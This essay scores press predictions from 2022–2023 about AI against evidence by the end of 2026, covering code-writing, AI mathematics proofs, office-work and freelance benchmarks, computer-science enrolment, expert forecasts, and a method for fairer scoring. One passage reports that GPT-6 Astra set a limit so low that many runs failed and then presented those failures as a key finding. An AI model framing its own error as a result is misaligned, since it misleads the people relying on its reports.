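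Coyne was right about the code. In October 2026, Infobae, citing an Anthropic securities filing, reported that the company's model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers are still needed to direct and review the work, but Coyne did not say when people would no longer be needed.

Another Globe and Mail article from 2023 said that algorithms that could "displace software developers or diagnose diseases" had been science fiction a decade earlier. The claim about diagnosis is too vague to score. A program that finds one kind of tumour in one kind of scan would satisfy it, but a reader might picture a machine that can replace the family doctor. To test the stronger reading, researchers would have to compare AI with doctors on ordinary patients, including those who describe their symptoms badly.

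None of the passages Pedersen quotes promised new mathematics, the field where AI advanced most in late 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. On 24 November, it released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in analysis. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version of the proof.

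The same systems do less well at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

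Somebody still has to find and correct the AI's mistakes, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI has taken over 65% of the work. But Epoch AI did remove one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and the group now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

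### Teachers, programmers and translators

The Economist's April 2023 headline, "ChatGPT could replace telemarketers, teachers and traders", gives no date or number of jobs, and "could" allows for almost any outcome. Schools still depend on human teachers in 2026, but that does not contradict the headline.

Claims that AI will replace translators are just as hard to judge, because translators may keep their jobs but earn less for correcting machine drafts.

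Tests on paid work are more precise. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system scored 2.5% when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Despite this rapid rise, human judges still found Claude Fable 5's work worse than the professional's on more than four in five projects.

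Business Standard reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes had fallen by more than 12% in a year. Over two years, it fell 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. A general decline in college enrolment does not explain the undergraduate fall, since the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows total undergraduate enrolment up 0.6%. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the changes across higher education to uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also to affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans. The loan limits may explain part of the larger fall among graduate students.

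Enrolment shows what students expect, not how many programmers have lost work. If students are too pessimistic, their fear could leave employers short of programmers in 2030, even though the jobs survived. Marche described the humanities as collapsing while computer science triumphed, and did not foresee that students would turn away from computer science.

Experts do not expect AI to take over all office work any time soon. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If they are right, readers who concluded in 2023 that chatbots would replace most professionals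 within a few years expected far too much. But the respondents answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and AI can take many jobs without beating the best professionals in every occupation.

### Articles that told readers to expect less

Some newspapers were too pessimistic about AI's progress shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Vicsek and colleagues found more talk of disappointment than of hype in coverage from the year to June 2022. They quote a Wall Street Journal article from the first half of 2022, *Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn’t always match reality*, in which Karen Hao and Miles Kruppa wrote that researchers thought it was "now time to reset expectations". ChatGPT came out less than a year later. Other articles in the sample described AI's progress as a slow evolution, and some welcomed this because it preserved jobs. These articles suggested,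 for example, that AI would support programmers and teachers without replacing them.

These articles often claimed both that existing products did less than their makers had promised, which was true of IBM's Watson, and that progress would be gradual, which was wrong. A Washington Post essay by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell mostly made the first point. They asked engineers to build models for particular tasks and journalists to hold companies to account, and nothing that happened by 2026 makes that bad advice.

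Statements that language models cannot reason or understand must also be separated into claims about results and claims about the mind. In 2020, Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti wrote that GPT-3 was as intelligent as "an old typewriter", which Pedersen quotes with approval. Times Higher Education's *Thank you ChatGPT for exposing the banality of undergraduate essays* called ChatGPT's output a "simulation of comprehension" that was "utterly divorced from insight about the real world".

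Claude has written a proof, which is a chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold. Readers who took critics' earlier statements to mean that these systems could never work through a hard problem were therefore badly misled. The critics were describing much weaker systems, and their descriptions may have been fair at the time, but they did not predict well what later systems could do. Philosophers can still dispute whether Claude understands the proof it wrote.

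### Eight claims compared

The table scores eight claims from named publications:

| Claim | Where and when | Deadline | Evidence by the end of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make search engines obsolete | Hearing, Fortune, February 2023 | Two years | Google's search revenue and number of searches are still growing | Not met |
| Academia will take ten years to face AI writing | Marche, The Atlantic, December 2022 | 2032 | Most institutions had course policies by 2024 | Exceeded |
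| Professors can no longer give take-home exams | Bryan, quoted in The Atlantic, December 2022 | Immediate | Models solve research-level problems | Met, though probably later than claimed |
| AI could "save our planet" | The Globe and Mail, 2022 | None | No agreed way to measure it | Too vague to judge |
| AI can diagnose diseases | The Globe and Mail, 2023 | None | Depends on the disease and the patients | Too vague to judge |
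| ChatGPT could replace teachers | The Economist, April 2023 | None | Schools still depend on teachers | Too vague to judge |
| AI will write its own code and not need people | Coyne, The Globe and Mail, May 2023 | None | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, under human direction | Met for code; the rest is too vague to judge |
| It is time to lower expectations of AI | Hao and Kruppa, The Wall Street Journal, 2022 | None | ChatGPT, then AI proofs of long-open problems | Exceeded |

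Of the eight expectations, only the one about search clearly failed, and two were too low. The most common fault was vagueness. Readers can take a vague claim to mean almost anything, and no one can show that the writer was wrong.

The public's expectations are harder to judge, because surveys usually ask about periods that have not ended. For example, the Americans who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years were making a forecast that runs to the mid-2040s.

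### Lucky guesses and habitual doubt

One objection to this kind of scoring is that later success does not excuse a claim made without evidence. Suppose the makers of Quill, the imaginary chatbot for tenants, announce that its letters contain no mistakes, but take two years to make that true. A tenant who trusted the announcement in the first month could still have lost her case over a faulty letter. Similarly, Bryan's remark about take-home exams is truer now than when he made it, but that does not make it a careful judgement of ChatGPT in 2022.

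Sceptics should also give their readers evidence, because people may make bad plans if a newspaper keeps writing that AI has stalled. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) opens with Damia Sargent, who was a high-school senior in 2022 when a small computing college sent her a brochure, and who enrolled several months later. Someone making that choice needed to know what AI might do to programming jobs by the time she graduated, and an article about how slow AI progress protected programmers would have misled her. There is no sign that Sargent read such an article, but many students faced the same decision.

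A simple calculation shows why neither habit is safe. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose companies promise ten breakthroughs and five arrive:

- An enthusiast who gives each a 90% chance scores (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.41.
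- A sceptic who gives each a 10% chance also scores 0.41.
- Someone who gives each a 50% chance scores 0.25.
- Someone who gives 80% to the five that arrive and 20% to the others scores 0.04.

If only one breakthrough arrives, the sceptic scores 0.09 and the enthusiast 0.73. Doubt is therefore a sensible habit when most promises fail, and Vicsek and colleagues cite research showing that many forecasts about new technologies have been wrong. But a reporter who doubts out of habit can't identify the promise that will succeed without looking at each claim separately, for example by asking who has tested the system and how fast its results are improving.

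### Choosing which claims to score

The eight verdicts do not show what share of the coverage was right, because the claims are not a random sample. Pedersen had picked out four of them as examples of hype, so those four are probably more extravagant than the average sentence about AI. Vicsek and colleagues chose the Wall Street Journal article to illustrate disappointment. The Atlantic and Fortune articles are easy to find partly because their headlines were so bold. A scorer could make either the press or AI sceptics look wrong by choosing which claims to include.

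The results also depend on which claims are counted separately and when they are checked. If The Independent's "Google is done" had its own row, the number of clear failures would double, although it is much the same prediction as Fortune's. Coyne's remark about machines that write their own code would have looked much further from the truth if checked in December 2023.

Researchers could reduce these problems by taking the following steps:

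1. Choose the newspapers, dates and search terms before reading any articles.
2. Draw articles at random, and extract every claim about what AI can or will do, including the dull ones.
3. Write down what would count as success for each claim before looking up the evidence.
4. Combine claims that repeat the same prediction, and record how many articles made it.
5. Have two people score each claim without knowing who published it, and report how often they agree.
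6. Report the vague claims as a separate result. Dropping them would favour writers who never commit themselves.

If 40% of 200 randomly chosen claims failed, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. With eight claims, it would be about 34 points, too wide to tell a reliable newspaper from a poor one.

These steps cannot remove hindsight, because anyone who scores the claims of 2023 today already knows roughly how things turned out. To avoid this, researchers could collect a random sample of newspaper claims about AI from December 2026, agree now on what would prove each one right or wrong, and score them in 2030.
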